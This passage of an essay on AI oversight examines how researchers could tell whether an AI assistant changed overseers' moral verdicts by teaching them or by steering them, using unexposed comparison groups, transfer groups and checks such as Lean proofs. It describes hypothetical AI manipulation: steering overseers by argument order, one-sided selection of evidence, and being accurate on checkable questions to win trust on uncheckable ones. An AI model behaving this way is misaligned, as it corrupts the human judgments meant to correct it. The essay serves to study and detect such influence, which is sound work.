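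The random walk also leaves out the effect of order. Without a pull, a person's final position is the sum of their steps, so the order of those steps makes no difference. In this model, people spread out because different thoughts happen to occur to them. Order matters when an earlier thought changes how a person responds to a later one, as it did with the suit. Researchers could separate these two causes by giving several groups the same considerations in different orders and letting other groups find their own.

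Group averages can hide much of this movement. If forty people each take 100 random steps independently, most of the movement cancels out, and the standard deviation of the group's average is only about 1.6 (10 divided by the square root of 40). Two such groups would usually have similar averages even though their members had scattered widely. If the forty people talk constantly and all move together, the average wanders as far as a single person would, with a standard deviation of 10. So groups whose members reflect in private can have matching averages even if the members don't converge at all, while groups that deliberate together may differ simply because each one took its own path.

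### What realists and anti-realists expect

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If careful reflection tends to discover such truths, they would draw people toward the same view from very different starting points, like the pull in the table. Forethought suggests that even aliens and AIs might converge with humans in that case. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the correct view could seem so strange that people would not want to act on it, or would avoid learning about it.

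Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. The essay concentrates on subjectivists, who think that what is right depends on a person's own attitudes, perhaps after idealized deliberation. Subjectivists have less reason to expect everyone's reflection to reach the same endpoint. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that subjectivism fits with there being one objectively correct way to idealize everyone's attitudes. A person who is suspicious of objective moral truth has little reason to follow an objectively correct procedure over the one they prefer.

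Without such a procedure, people who reflect have to settle many "free parameters", questions that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best or what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Others would have to decide whether anything besides well-being matters, and how quickly a good loses value as there is more of it. The method of reflection also has free parameters. People must decide how much weight to give intuitions against simple principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far from their starting views they are willing to go. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that relying on shared human preferences to settle all this is like relying on two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

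The comparison depends on how much agreement each task requires. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to produce a nearly ideal future, which they assume is a very narrow target. An overseer only has to say whether the hospital's AI system acted acceptably. People who disagree about the exact value of honesty can all object to the same lie. The free parameters are therefore a much weaker reason to expect disagreement about verdicts like these, except when the considerations are closely balanced.

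But agreement on ordinary cases may not extend to unusual ones. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasant experiences and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both favor curing diseases. According to Forethought, they agree because health serves both aims, and they would disagree once technology could optimize a life for either one. An unexposed group's agreement about present-day medicine is therefore only weak evidence that its members would agree in the situations future AI systems may create.

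Neither theory makes a firm prediction about a particular study. A realist can expect two groups to disagree after two weeks because the question is hard, and an anti-realist can expect agreement among people with similar upbringings. Realists and anti-realists differ more in how they would interpret lasting disagreement. A realist would conclude that at least one group was wrong, whereas an anti-realist could say that neither was. Agreement wouldn't prove realism, since shared psychology could produce it, as Hassan argued about moral progress. Developers don't need to settle this dispute to measure how far people converge on the cases they care about.

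### Comparing the AI with a range of endpoints

If reflection can end in several places, researchers can look for all of them. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests something similar in answer to Sobel's problem of too many voices. The post discusses coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The post suggests simulating many versions of a person, developed from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. Yudkowsky commented below the post that his original proposal already involved evaluating a spread of possibilities. In his view, the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model.

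Overseers can likewise use many unexposed groups and treat their endpoints as a distribution. Suppose twenty groups read the hospital record separately and all finish between 28% and 45% approval. An exposed group that finishes at 70% is then well outside the range that different paths normally produce, and the AI becomes the likely explanation. If ten of the groups instead finish near 35% and the other ten near 70%, the exposed group's result is unremarkable. The test therefore does not need a single endpoint, and the spread of the unexposed groups' endpoints also shows how path-dependent people's reflection is on this case.

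A result within the range doesn't rule out steering. In the evenly split case, groups may finish near 70% whenever someone happens to raise the family's wishes first. An assistant that always starts there could bring every exposed group to 70%, and each group would look normal when researchers compared it with the unexposed ones. Researchers also need several exposed groups to notice the pattern. If either endpoint were equally likely without steering, five exposed groups would all reach 70% only about 3% of the time.

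Such a pattern would show that the assistant had influence, but not that the influence was bad, because a clear explanation of both sides might also bring every group to the same verdict. Researchers could then have the assistant make the same points to new groups in reverse order. If approval fell to 35%, the order would be responsible. If it stayed at 70%, the points, or the way the assistant put them, would be a better explanation.

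A wide distribution also weakens the test. If unexposed groups end with anywhere between 20% and 80% support for a view, almost any exposed group will fall inside that range, and researchers must decide how much of it to accept as a tolerance margin. The distribution also depends on whom they recruit and how they organize the discussion, so in designing the study they have to make the choices that the method of reflection leaves open.

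A distribution of verdicts also doesn't determine which one developers should train on. The average of 35% and 70% is 52.5%, which none of the groups reached. A parliament needs a voting rule, and people who disagree about the case may also disagree about the rule. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* gives a more modest answer when the question is which life is better for a person: if some well-informed versions of that person would recommend one life and others another, perhaps neither is better for them. A developer could likewise treat a case that divides unexposed groups as having no settled verdict, and avoid training an AI to be confident about it.

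Some subjectivists accept that reflection leaves such questions open, and believe that people then have to choose their values because there is nothing left to discover. On this view, it matters if an assistant steers people, even when both endpoints are reasonable. An assistant that takes every group to 70% has made a choice that belonged to the overseers, and the absence of groups at 35% is the evidence.

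## The view that an AI can find reasons no unexposed person would

If an exposed group reaches a verdict far outside the range of verdicts from twenty unexposed groups, the AI probably caused the difference. But it may have done so by giving people a good reason that none of the twenty groups thought of.

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill predict that AI will very likely come to reason about ethics better than any human can, and will raise considerations that people "might never have thought of". They quote Bostrom's suggestion that even the most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If this is even roughly right, a test based on what people would conclude unaided would reject the arguments that make an AI's advice worth having, and an excellent adviser would fail it more often than a mediocre one.

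People may also miss a reason because nobody present has a stake in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much past moral progress came about because mistreated people protested and argued on their own behalf. Chickens can't do this, and neither could an artificial mind designed never to complain. A room full of careful people might all overlook a consideration in favor of such a being, or in favor of someone absent, like the patient in the hospital record.

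### Discoveries that people could check

In mathematics and board games, AI has found things that people without it had not, and people could then establish whether it was right.

One case is the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for three of the switches, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in that position. The puzzle is to work out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 settings, and each further switch doubles the number. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps to solve the hardest puzzles with n switches.

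In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof gives an algorithm whose exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), which is smaller than cn for large enough n, however small c is. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic released its own refutation, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

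Unexposed experts had 27 years to find such an algorithm. About two years before the refutation, Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, drafted a post on why people believe that certain other problems have no fast solution. He published it after the refutation as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One of his reasons was that many people had looked for a fast solution and failed, which he said "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". Likewise, when an unexposed group fails to reproduce a verdict change, the developer learns something worth noting but not conclusive.

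Go players had reflected on the game for thousands of years without an AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, who concluded after losing to the program AlphaGo in 2017 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". In his view, players had agreed on a good deal that was wrong.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes research on Go players in South Korea's army who had no access to the new neural-network programs, and so were close to an unexposed group. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Anyone who had used the soldiers as the standard would have attributed the other players' new moves to undue influence, when those players had in fact improved. But access does not always help. Bilalić and colleagues also analyzed more than 11.6 million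 decisions by elite chess players and found that neural-network programs had not yet made a significant difference to the best of them.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach an AI's discoveries to people directly. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its internal states for patterns that were stronger in the lines of play it chose than in those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after studying examples of it, and if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

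Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles based on these concepts. They then saw how AlphaZero would have continued in each puzzle, with no explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last round.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
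| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move left a weakness around Black's king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop.

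Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They had no control group of grandmasters who attempted both rounds without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so easier puzzles or a greater willingness to try strange moves could explain some of the gain. They did include a control for the AI student, which improved much less when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games.

### What made the new ideas recognizable as learning

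The chess study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's own move, so the scores measure how often the grandmasters agreed with the system that taught them. That agreement counts as learning because AlphaZero's moves win games, and the rules determine who has won regardless of where an idea came from. Agreement with a moral adviser should not count as evidence of learning. If overseers agree with an assistant more often after talking to it, their agreement is what researchers are trying to explain.

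Mathematicians have a similar check in Lean, which accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules, whoever wrote it. Fortnow takes a similar approach when he reads proofs himself. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he says he assumes any new proof is wrong until it convinces him otherwise. Once a proof has passed, it no longer matters that unexposed people failed to find it.

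A check like this is useful because finding an answer can be much harder than checking one. In 3-SAT, for example, finding a setting that satisfies hundreds of rules may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed setting against each rule.

Checking an AI's proof still takes some human judgment. Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that if someone translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly, the computer may verify a different theorem from the one intended. People therefore have to read the statement of the theorem, which is a much smaller job than judging the whole argument. It can also matter who does the reading. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news report, the outside team that worked through OpenAI's refutation included Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the refuted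 hypothesis. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team rewrote it before publication.

People can also check an argument without understanding it. As a graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours verifying every step of a handwritten proof, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he couldn't explain it. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but overseers' verdicts train an AI to handle cases that nobody has examined yet. Overseers therefore need to be able to apply a new reason elsewhere, which is why the grandmasters' final round used new puzzles.

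### Which verdicts have a check

Many moral verdicts rest partly on facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. In the hospital case, the assistant pointed out that some patients want their relatives to hear bad news first. Researchers can survey patients to find out how many do. The point is much weaker if 2% want this than if 60% do, and it makes no difference that an AI suggested the question.

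The Forethought essay also mentions "transparent" errors, mistakes in reasoning that the people who made them recognize once someone points them out. An overseer might approve of the AI system's silence in one record and condemn it in another that differs only in the patient's name. Anyone can compare the two records and confirm that the verdicts are inconsistent. But the comparison doesn't show which verdict to give up, just as logic couldn't settle whether the woman with the suit had to donate. An assistant could point out a real inconsistency and then steer people toward the resolution it preferred.

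The weight of a consideration is harder to check. Suppose everyone accepts that 60% of patients want their relatives to hear first, that nobody knows what this patient wants, and that the family has asked that the patient not be told. Overseers still have to decide how much the family's request counts against the patient's claim to know. Researchers could ask people what weight they would give it, but that would be another poll of unexposed people, whose authority is already in dispute.

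Most verdict changes probably mix these elements, and researchers can try to separate them. Suppose 16 overseers switched to approval after talking to the assistant, and ten of them say they would switch back if its claim about patients were false. If a survey of patients supports the claim, those ten changes have some support that doesn't depend on the AI, but only some, because the assistant chose which facts to mention. If the survey contradicts the claim, the ten have lost their reason for approving, although approval might still be right on other grounds. Fortnow similarly notes on the blog Computational Complexity that results based on the exponential time hypothesis may be true even if it is false. The other six changes can't be checked this way, so comparison with an unexposed group may be the best evidence available for them.

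### How likely a group is to miss a good reason

The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the group was to find the reason if there was one. If 20 people think about a case separately and each has probability p of finding a particular reason, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − p)^20.

| Chance that one person finds it | All 20 miss it | All 40 miss it | People needed for a 95% chance that someone finds it |
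|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0.01% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.6% | about 30,000 |

The last row uses a real estimate. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make the 37th move it played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An unexposed group of any practical size would almost certainly have missed that move. Since a program of this kind became publicly available in 2017, human players have matched the AI's moves much more often.

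These figures assume that people miss things independently, and people with similar backgrounds probably don't. Suppose each nurse has a 10% chance of thinking of a certain point and administrators never think of it. Ten nurses and ten administrators will all miss it 35% of the time. If researchers instead toss a coin to choose one profession and recruit all 20 people from it, the group will miss the point 56% of the time, because half of such groups will contain only administrators.

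Even if someone in the unexposed group finds the reason, the group's approval rate may barely change. If each of 40 overseers has a 5% chance of finding it, then on average two of them will. If both switch from disapproval to approval but don't tell the others why, approval will rise only from 30% to 35%, whereas the assistant tells everyone in the exposed group. Researchers who compared only the percentages would report that the change was not reproduced, even though the unexposed group had found the reason behind it. They can detect this by asking overseers to write down their reasons. Group discussion would spread the reason further, but it would also give eloquence and conformity more influence.

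The chance that the group will miss some reasons also changes how much a developer should conclude from the test. The earlier calculation started from even odds and assumed that an unexposed group reproduces 80% of changes due to learning and 20% of those due to influence. If half of all real insights are beyond the group's reach, it reproduces only 40% of the changes due to learning.

*probability of learning after a failure = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 43%*

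*probability of learning after a match = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%*

Before, these figures were 20% and 80%. A match is still fairly good evidence of learning, but a failure now leaves the developer close to even odds. If three-quarters of real insights were out of reach, the group would reproduce learning and influence equally often, so the test could not tell them apart. These estimates are slightly too pessimistic, because they assume that the group never reaches the new verdict by accident when the insight is out of reach. If it did so 20% of the time, as it does with mere influence, the 43% after a failure would become 38%, and the 67% after a match would become 71%.

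Nobody has measured what share of an AI's insights people could not reach without it. That share probably rises as AI improves, so a test that works for one assistant may not work for its successor. Developers could estimate the share roughly by counting how many of an AI's confirmed factual points unexposed groups miss, but they would be guessing if they applied the same figure to judgments about how much weight a consideration deserves.

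### Errors that neither the person nor the AI can detect

Someone manipulated by an AI could also say that it had found reasons they would have missed. Dai gave the example of an AI that talks someone into an ideology. Christiano suggested in reply that when a message contains a false claim, the ideal remedy is to explain the error. Dai answered that the claim might be a philosophical one whose error neither the person nor their own AI could detect. They might first need to know what kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy, and nobody has settled that.

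Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that some ideas may be so potent that merely considering one makes a person very likely to adopt it. They compare such an idea to a black hole because it might also discourage further changes of mind. An unexposed group would probably fail to reproduce either the change of mind of someone who had adopted such an idea or that of someone who had learned a deep truth, so the test would probably not distinguish the two. Counting how many intelligent people the idea had convinced would not help either, because almost everyone who had heard it would recommend it.

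The speed of the change may be a clue to whether the overseers understood the AI's reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would quickly accept whatever they might conclude after millions of years of reflection, and compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If no unexposed person would reach an insight, it is fair to ask how forty overseers came to accept it in an afternoon. The insight may have been hard to find but easy to follow, like a solution to 3-SAT, or the overseers may have taken the AI's word for something they couldn't follow.

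Mathematicians also sometimes accept arguments they don't fully understand. Fortnow admits on the blog Computational Complexity that he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted the authors and other readers. He could hope that some of those readers had checked the proofs. But overseers who defer to an AI on a moral question that can't be checked have no such readers to rely on, and through their ratings the developer gets the AI's opinion back as if it were an independent human judgment.

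A good record on checkable questions would justify some trust, but less than it might seem to. An AI trying to mislead people about values would have a strong reason to be accurate wherever they could check its answers.

Christiano thought Dai's problem could arise only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know but the person and their AI do not. For such cases he proposed a kind of postponement, in which a person could tell their AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen material for any new moral progress. He worried that people would still argue online in the meantime.

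Developers are better placed to wait, because they decide which verdicts to train on. They could hold back any verdict change that neither an independent check nor an unexposed group supports. This seems a sensible default, although waiting could prolong a serious wrong if the AI was right. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people slaughter about 200 million chickens each day, and if an AI had correctly identified a wrong on that scale, a year's delay would allow a great deal of harm. During the delay, researchers could test whether the AI's reasons still persuade people who read them in neutral wording without knowing the source, though a false philosophical argument might pass that test too.

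## What "the same evidence and time" requires

An unexposed group is meant to have the same evidence and time as the people who worked with the AI. Whether it has the same evidence depends on whether arguments count as evidence. If they do, the unexposed overseers need to hear the AI assistant's arguments about the hospital case, and then they are no longer fully unexposed. If they don't, researchers can withhold the arguments, but the two groups will have had different things to think about.

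People who see agreement between the groups as a sign of learning want researchers to withhold the AI's arguments from the unexposed group. Others expect an AI to find reasons that people would miss, so they regard a group without those reasons as less informed. If reflection is path-dependent, even giving the unexposed group every argument may not make the groups equal.

### Why an argument can work as evidence

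Suppose page 2 of the hospital record shows that no doctor was on the ward that evening, and a rule on page 9 allows patients to hear a prognosis only with a doctor present. The assistant points out that the AI system could not properly have told the patient the prognosis that evening, whatever the family wanted. The assistant has added no facts, since both pages were already in the record.

An ideal Bayesian, who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them on learning something new, would gain nothing from this argument. The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), explains why. Bayesians require degrees of belief to be coherent, which means that nobody can offer the believer a series of bets, at odds the believer thinks fair, that loses in every possible state of the world. Logical truths hold in every possible state,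 so betting against one is a sure loss, and a coherent reasoner must be certain of all of them. If L is the truth that pages 2 and 9 together rule out telling the patient, and h is any hypothesis about the case, then

*P(h | L) = P(h), because P(L) = 1.*

The ideal reasoner saw the implication on reaching page 9. They might still learn something from the assistant's choice of this argument over others, but that choice would be evidence about the assistant.

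Garber thinks this picture fails to describe how scientists learn. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. On the ideal account, evidence that old could not have raised his confidence, yet it did. According to Garber, Einstein gained confidence from discovering that his theory implied the old observation. *Logical Induction*, a paper on reasoning under this kind of uncertainty, contrasts a fair coin that no one can see, where no amount of thought will move anyone from 50%, with a distant digit of pi, where a person who thinks long enough can rightly move from 10% to near certainty without observing anything new.

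Ian Hacking had suggested in 1967 using the theory to judge people by the possibilities they have not yet ruled out. Garber's remedy is similar. He lets a reasoner be unsure whether one statement implies another, and treats finding out as a discovery like any other. Say an overseer has not put the two pages together, and thinks it 50% likely that the record left the system no choice. She would be 70% confident that the system acted acceptably if it had no choice and 10% confident if it had one, so her overall confidence is 40%. When the assistant shows her the implication, her confidence should rise to 70%.

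But she would also move to 70% if the assistant convinced her of an implication that did not hold. Because overseers are not logically omniscient, they can learn from a good argument but can also be misled by a fallacy. Neither withholding the AI's arguments nor supplying them therefore gives a comparison that is fair in every respect. Researchers can use several groups, withholding the arguments from some and supplying them to others.

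### Five groups

Suppose researchers randomly assign overseers to five groups. All read the hospital record, and 30% of each group approve of the system's silence at first. The final figures are invented.

| Group | What it gets besides the record | Approval at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection alone | Nothing | 38% |
| Source documents | The patient survey and hospital rules that the assistant used | 48% |
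| Human discussion | The same documents and an informed person to talk to | 53% |
| Transfer group | The same documents and the AI's considerations in neutral wording, with the source hidden | 62% |
| AI conversation | The same documents and the assistant itself | 70% |

The 40-point rise in the last group then divides into four parts. Reflection accounts for 8 points (38 − 30) and the documents for 10 (48 − 38). The content of the AI's reasons accounts for 14, since the *transfer group* received those reasons without any contact with the AI. The remaining 8 points come from delivery, meaning everything about the conversation that neutral wording removes, such as fluency, flattery, repetition and the authority people give to an AI.

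Human discussion helps interpret this sum, though it isn't part of it. Talking the case over with a person added 5 points to the documents' effect, so some of the AI's effect may come from conversation of any kind. The 17-point gap between human and AI conversation combines differences in content and delivery, because the human partner would have raised different arguments. Researchers could separate the two by giving the human partner the AI's list of reasons.

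The documents group should receive the whole survey and the full rules. If it gets only the passages the AI quoted, the AI will have selected the group's evidence, and some of the AI's influence will be mistaken for an effect of the documents.

The division also depends on the order of subtraction. If many of the AI's reasons restate the survey, a transfer group without the documents might reach 60%. We would then attribute 22 points to the AI's reasons and only 2 to the documents. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Subtracting the documents' effect first makes sense for overseers who could easily have read the survey themselves.

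Such a fine division requires large groups. With 40 people in each group, the difference between two approval rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. To reduce that margin to 4 points, researchers would need about 1,200 people per group, or somewhat fewer if they also used each person's first verdict.

Existing experiments give only a rough idea of how much delivery matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) estimate that a single tailored message had 79% of the effect of a full AI dialogue on belief in conspiracy theories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with one model and 52% with another. Neither comparison isolates delivery, because a longer exchange can also include more reasons.

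An AI also tells different people different things, so if the transfer group reads one standard list, it will miss the reply that changed a particular overseer's mind. A better design would pair each member of the transfer group with a member of the AI group, and give the transfer member a neutral version of whatever the AI told their partner.

### What neutral wording cannot fix

Neutral wording removes charm and pressure, but it doesn't correct a biased choice of material. If an AI, like Christiano's attacker, left out the points against the hospital's system, the transfer group gets a one-sided list, even if it is neutrally worded. A control group can also get one-sided material without any AI. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared AI conversations with information cards that were also deliberately written to favor one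 option. Their design can show what an AI adds to a one-sided presentation, but not the effect of the one-sidedness itself.

False claims can also survive rewriting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation, in political conversations, between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether listeners felt that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Somebody therefore has to check the claims before the transfer group reads them, or that group will go wrong in the same way as the exposed group.

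Rewriting can also remove too much. Suppose the assistant asks an overseer, "Would you want to learn this alone, at night, from a screen?" A careful editor might rewrite this as "Some patients prefer to receive a prognosis from a person during the day." The second version keeps the information but loses the invitation to imagine being the patient, which may be manipulative or may be the only way to grasp what is at stake. If the question was a good reason to change one's verdict, the transfer group's verdicts will shift too little, and researchers will attribute part of the content's effect to delivery. In the example, the true figures might be 18 points for content and 4 for delivery.

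The editor has to separate the AI's reasons from its rhetoric, and the test was supposed to avoid much of that judgment. Editors have also read the AI's arguments, so the AI may have influenced them too. Researchers could have two people rewrite each argument independently, then ask the exposed overseers whether they recognize their own reasons in each version. If they recognize them in only one, the wording matters more than the researchers assumed. Randomizing the order of the reasons would remove some of the path dependence.

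One way to deal with selection is to add the best reasons on the other side. Suppose a second transfer group reads these alongside the AI's reasons and ends at 51% approval instead of 62%. Then 11 of the 14 points credited to the content of the AI's reasons depended on people reading only one side. If the group ends at 60%, the AI's reasons keep most of their effect even when people also read the opposing ones.

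It is less clear who should supply the opposing reasons. Unexposed overseers may produce weak ones, which would make the AI's case look stronger than it is. A second AI could do better, but then the verdict may depend on which AI argues more skillfully. Giving both sides the same number of reasons could also mislead. If there are nine good reasons for the system's view and only one against it, matching the nine means adding eight bad ones. Deliberative polls offer a human way to find opposing reasons. As Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt describe in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, participants talk in small groups with people who may disagree, and question a panel of experts. They may not find the best objection, but the AI doesn't choose which objections they hear.

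### Three meanings of equal time

An hour with an AI can contain far more material than an hour without one, so the simplest rule, giving every group the same number of hours, may not give them the same amount of evidence. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with four or five for the debaters, even after coaching. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

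So groups with equal hours may differ mainly in how much they hear. A researcher who doesn't notice this could mistake the effect of quantity for some special power of the AI. But if volume persuades people whether or not the claims are accurate, those who hear more haven't necessarily learned more.

A second rule is to match the number of points each group examines. If the assistant raised 37 points in 14 minutes, the unexposed group might get as long as it needs to examine 37 points of its own, which would be roughly two hours at the debaters' rate. This compensates for the AI's speed, but someone has to decide when two remarks make the same point. It also gives a minor detail of the ward schedule the same weight as the patient's right to know.

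The problem is greater when the AI searches before it answers. Suppose an assistant searches 20,000 pages of hospital ethics decisions and finds three that closely resemble the case. A person reading 30 pages an hour would need about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work, to read the same archive. A software developer in a study by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, described a similar but smaller gap, between two hours with AI and 20 without. Giving the unexposed group only the three decisions would give them the result of the AI's search, but with the whole archive and an afternoon to read it, they would almost certainly miss all three. Forty overseers could each read 500 pages in about 17 hours and then pool what they found, although each would then be selecting evidence for the other 39.

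The third rule is to let people reflect until their views settle. This comes closest to Krueger's purpose of making decisions faster without changing them. If unexposed people would reach the same verdict after a month, an equal-hours test would penalize the AI for being fast. Researchers could ask for verdicts weekly and stop when, say, fewer than 5% of people have changed their minds in each of the last two weeks.

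People also stop changing their minds because they are bored, or because they have told everyone what they think and don't want to back down. So a settled view is not always well considered. The woman in List's suit puzzle could settle on either of her conclusions and never change her mind.

Researchers can follow the unexposed group over time, instead of choosing a single stopping point, and see whether its percentage is moving toward the exposed group's 70%. Here are two invented outcomes.

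| Time without the AI | Approval if the AI mostly saved time | Approval if the AI changed the destination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 38% | 38% |
| 1 day | 47% | 43% |
| 1 week | 59% | 45% |
| 1 month | 68% | 45% |

An equal-hours test would use only the first row, where the two outcomes are identical. The second outcome could still mean the AI had found a good reason. A month also gives people many more chances to come across an AI.

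### Whether anyone is still unexposed

In February 2026, 24% of US adults used AI chatbots daily and 51% did not use them at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*. But 60% read the AI summaries in search results (Southern, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*), so some people who don't use chatbots still read what AI writes. In polling reported by Edelman in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

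Random assignment spreads this earlier exposure evenly across the groups, so a study can still measure the effect of one particular assistant, but it can't detect the effect of the earlier exposure itself. If a year of everyday chatbot use has already raised approval of the hospital's system from 20% to 30% among everyone, all five groups will start at 30%, and subtracting one group's result from another's won't reveal the 10-point rise. Recruiting only people who avoid AI would help a little, but they may differ from other overseers in age, profession or attitude to technology.

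The materials can also be exposed to AI influence. An AI may have drafted the hospital's rules or summarized the patient survey, and a briefing paper written by the assistant under study would expose every group to that assistant's choices. Researchers can trace who wrote a few key documents or use ones that predate modern chatbots, but older documents will contain little about AI systems in hospitals.

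Some participants will also use AI during the study itself. This makes the AI look more innocent than it is, because it pulls the unexposed group's verdicts toward those of the exposed group. If a share *c* of the group secretly consults a similar assistant and responds to it as the exposed group did, then

*observed gap = (1 − c) × true gap.*

In the example, the gap between the group that only reflected and the group that talked with an AI was 32 points. It would shrink to about 29 points if 10% of the reflection group also used AI, and to about 6 if 80% did. With a gap of 6 points, researchers would probably report that people had changed their minds in the same way without AI.

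Each of those rates is realistic for some recruitment platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about privacy and drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copying and pasting. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific of using AI, and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. None of the 50 people on Prolific whom they asked to avoid AI appeared to use it. Such requests do not always work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a crowd-work task in which up to 24% of people used AI after researchers had asked them not to.

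More direct evidence suggests that AI use is rare on Prolific in general. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 of their study submissions. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for nearly two-thirds of those. At that rate, a group of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one person who used it. That person would hardly affect the group's percentage if everyone worked privately, but could expose the other 39 to the AI's arguments in a discussion.

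A study of moral reflection may attract more AI use than the average survey. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more likely in longer and better-paid studies. More than half of the assisted submissions involved subjective answers, such as attitudes or evaluations, and about half involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. A verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" is a subjective answer in a fixed format. Workers also had little to lose, since they got paid for all 60 assisted submissions for which the researchers could confirm that the study had banned AI.

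Stricter rules create a different problem, because some people will not work without AI. When METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, it paid them $50 an hour and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One participant completed none of their no-AI tasks. Overseers who depend heavily on AI might likewise refuse to join an unexposed group or drop out partway, and those who remained would be people who were less open to its arguments from the start. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning the cases themselves, paying more and keeping the study short.

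A supervised room without phones or laptops would keep AI out for an afternoon, but not for the month that people might need to settle their views. Asking participants whether they have used AI is a poor substitute for supervision. When Sehgal and colleagues asked Prolific workers directly, only 11% said they had ever used AI on a study, although about 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT every week. In a second sample, of weekly users whose histories the researchers could read, 68% had used it on a study at least once. If the two samples are similar, at least 43% of the surveyed workers (68% of the 63%) had used AI on a study, and most of them did not say so.

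## How closely separate groups of people agree when none uses AI

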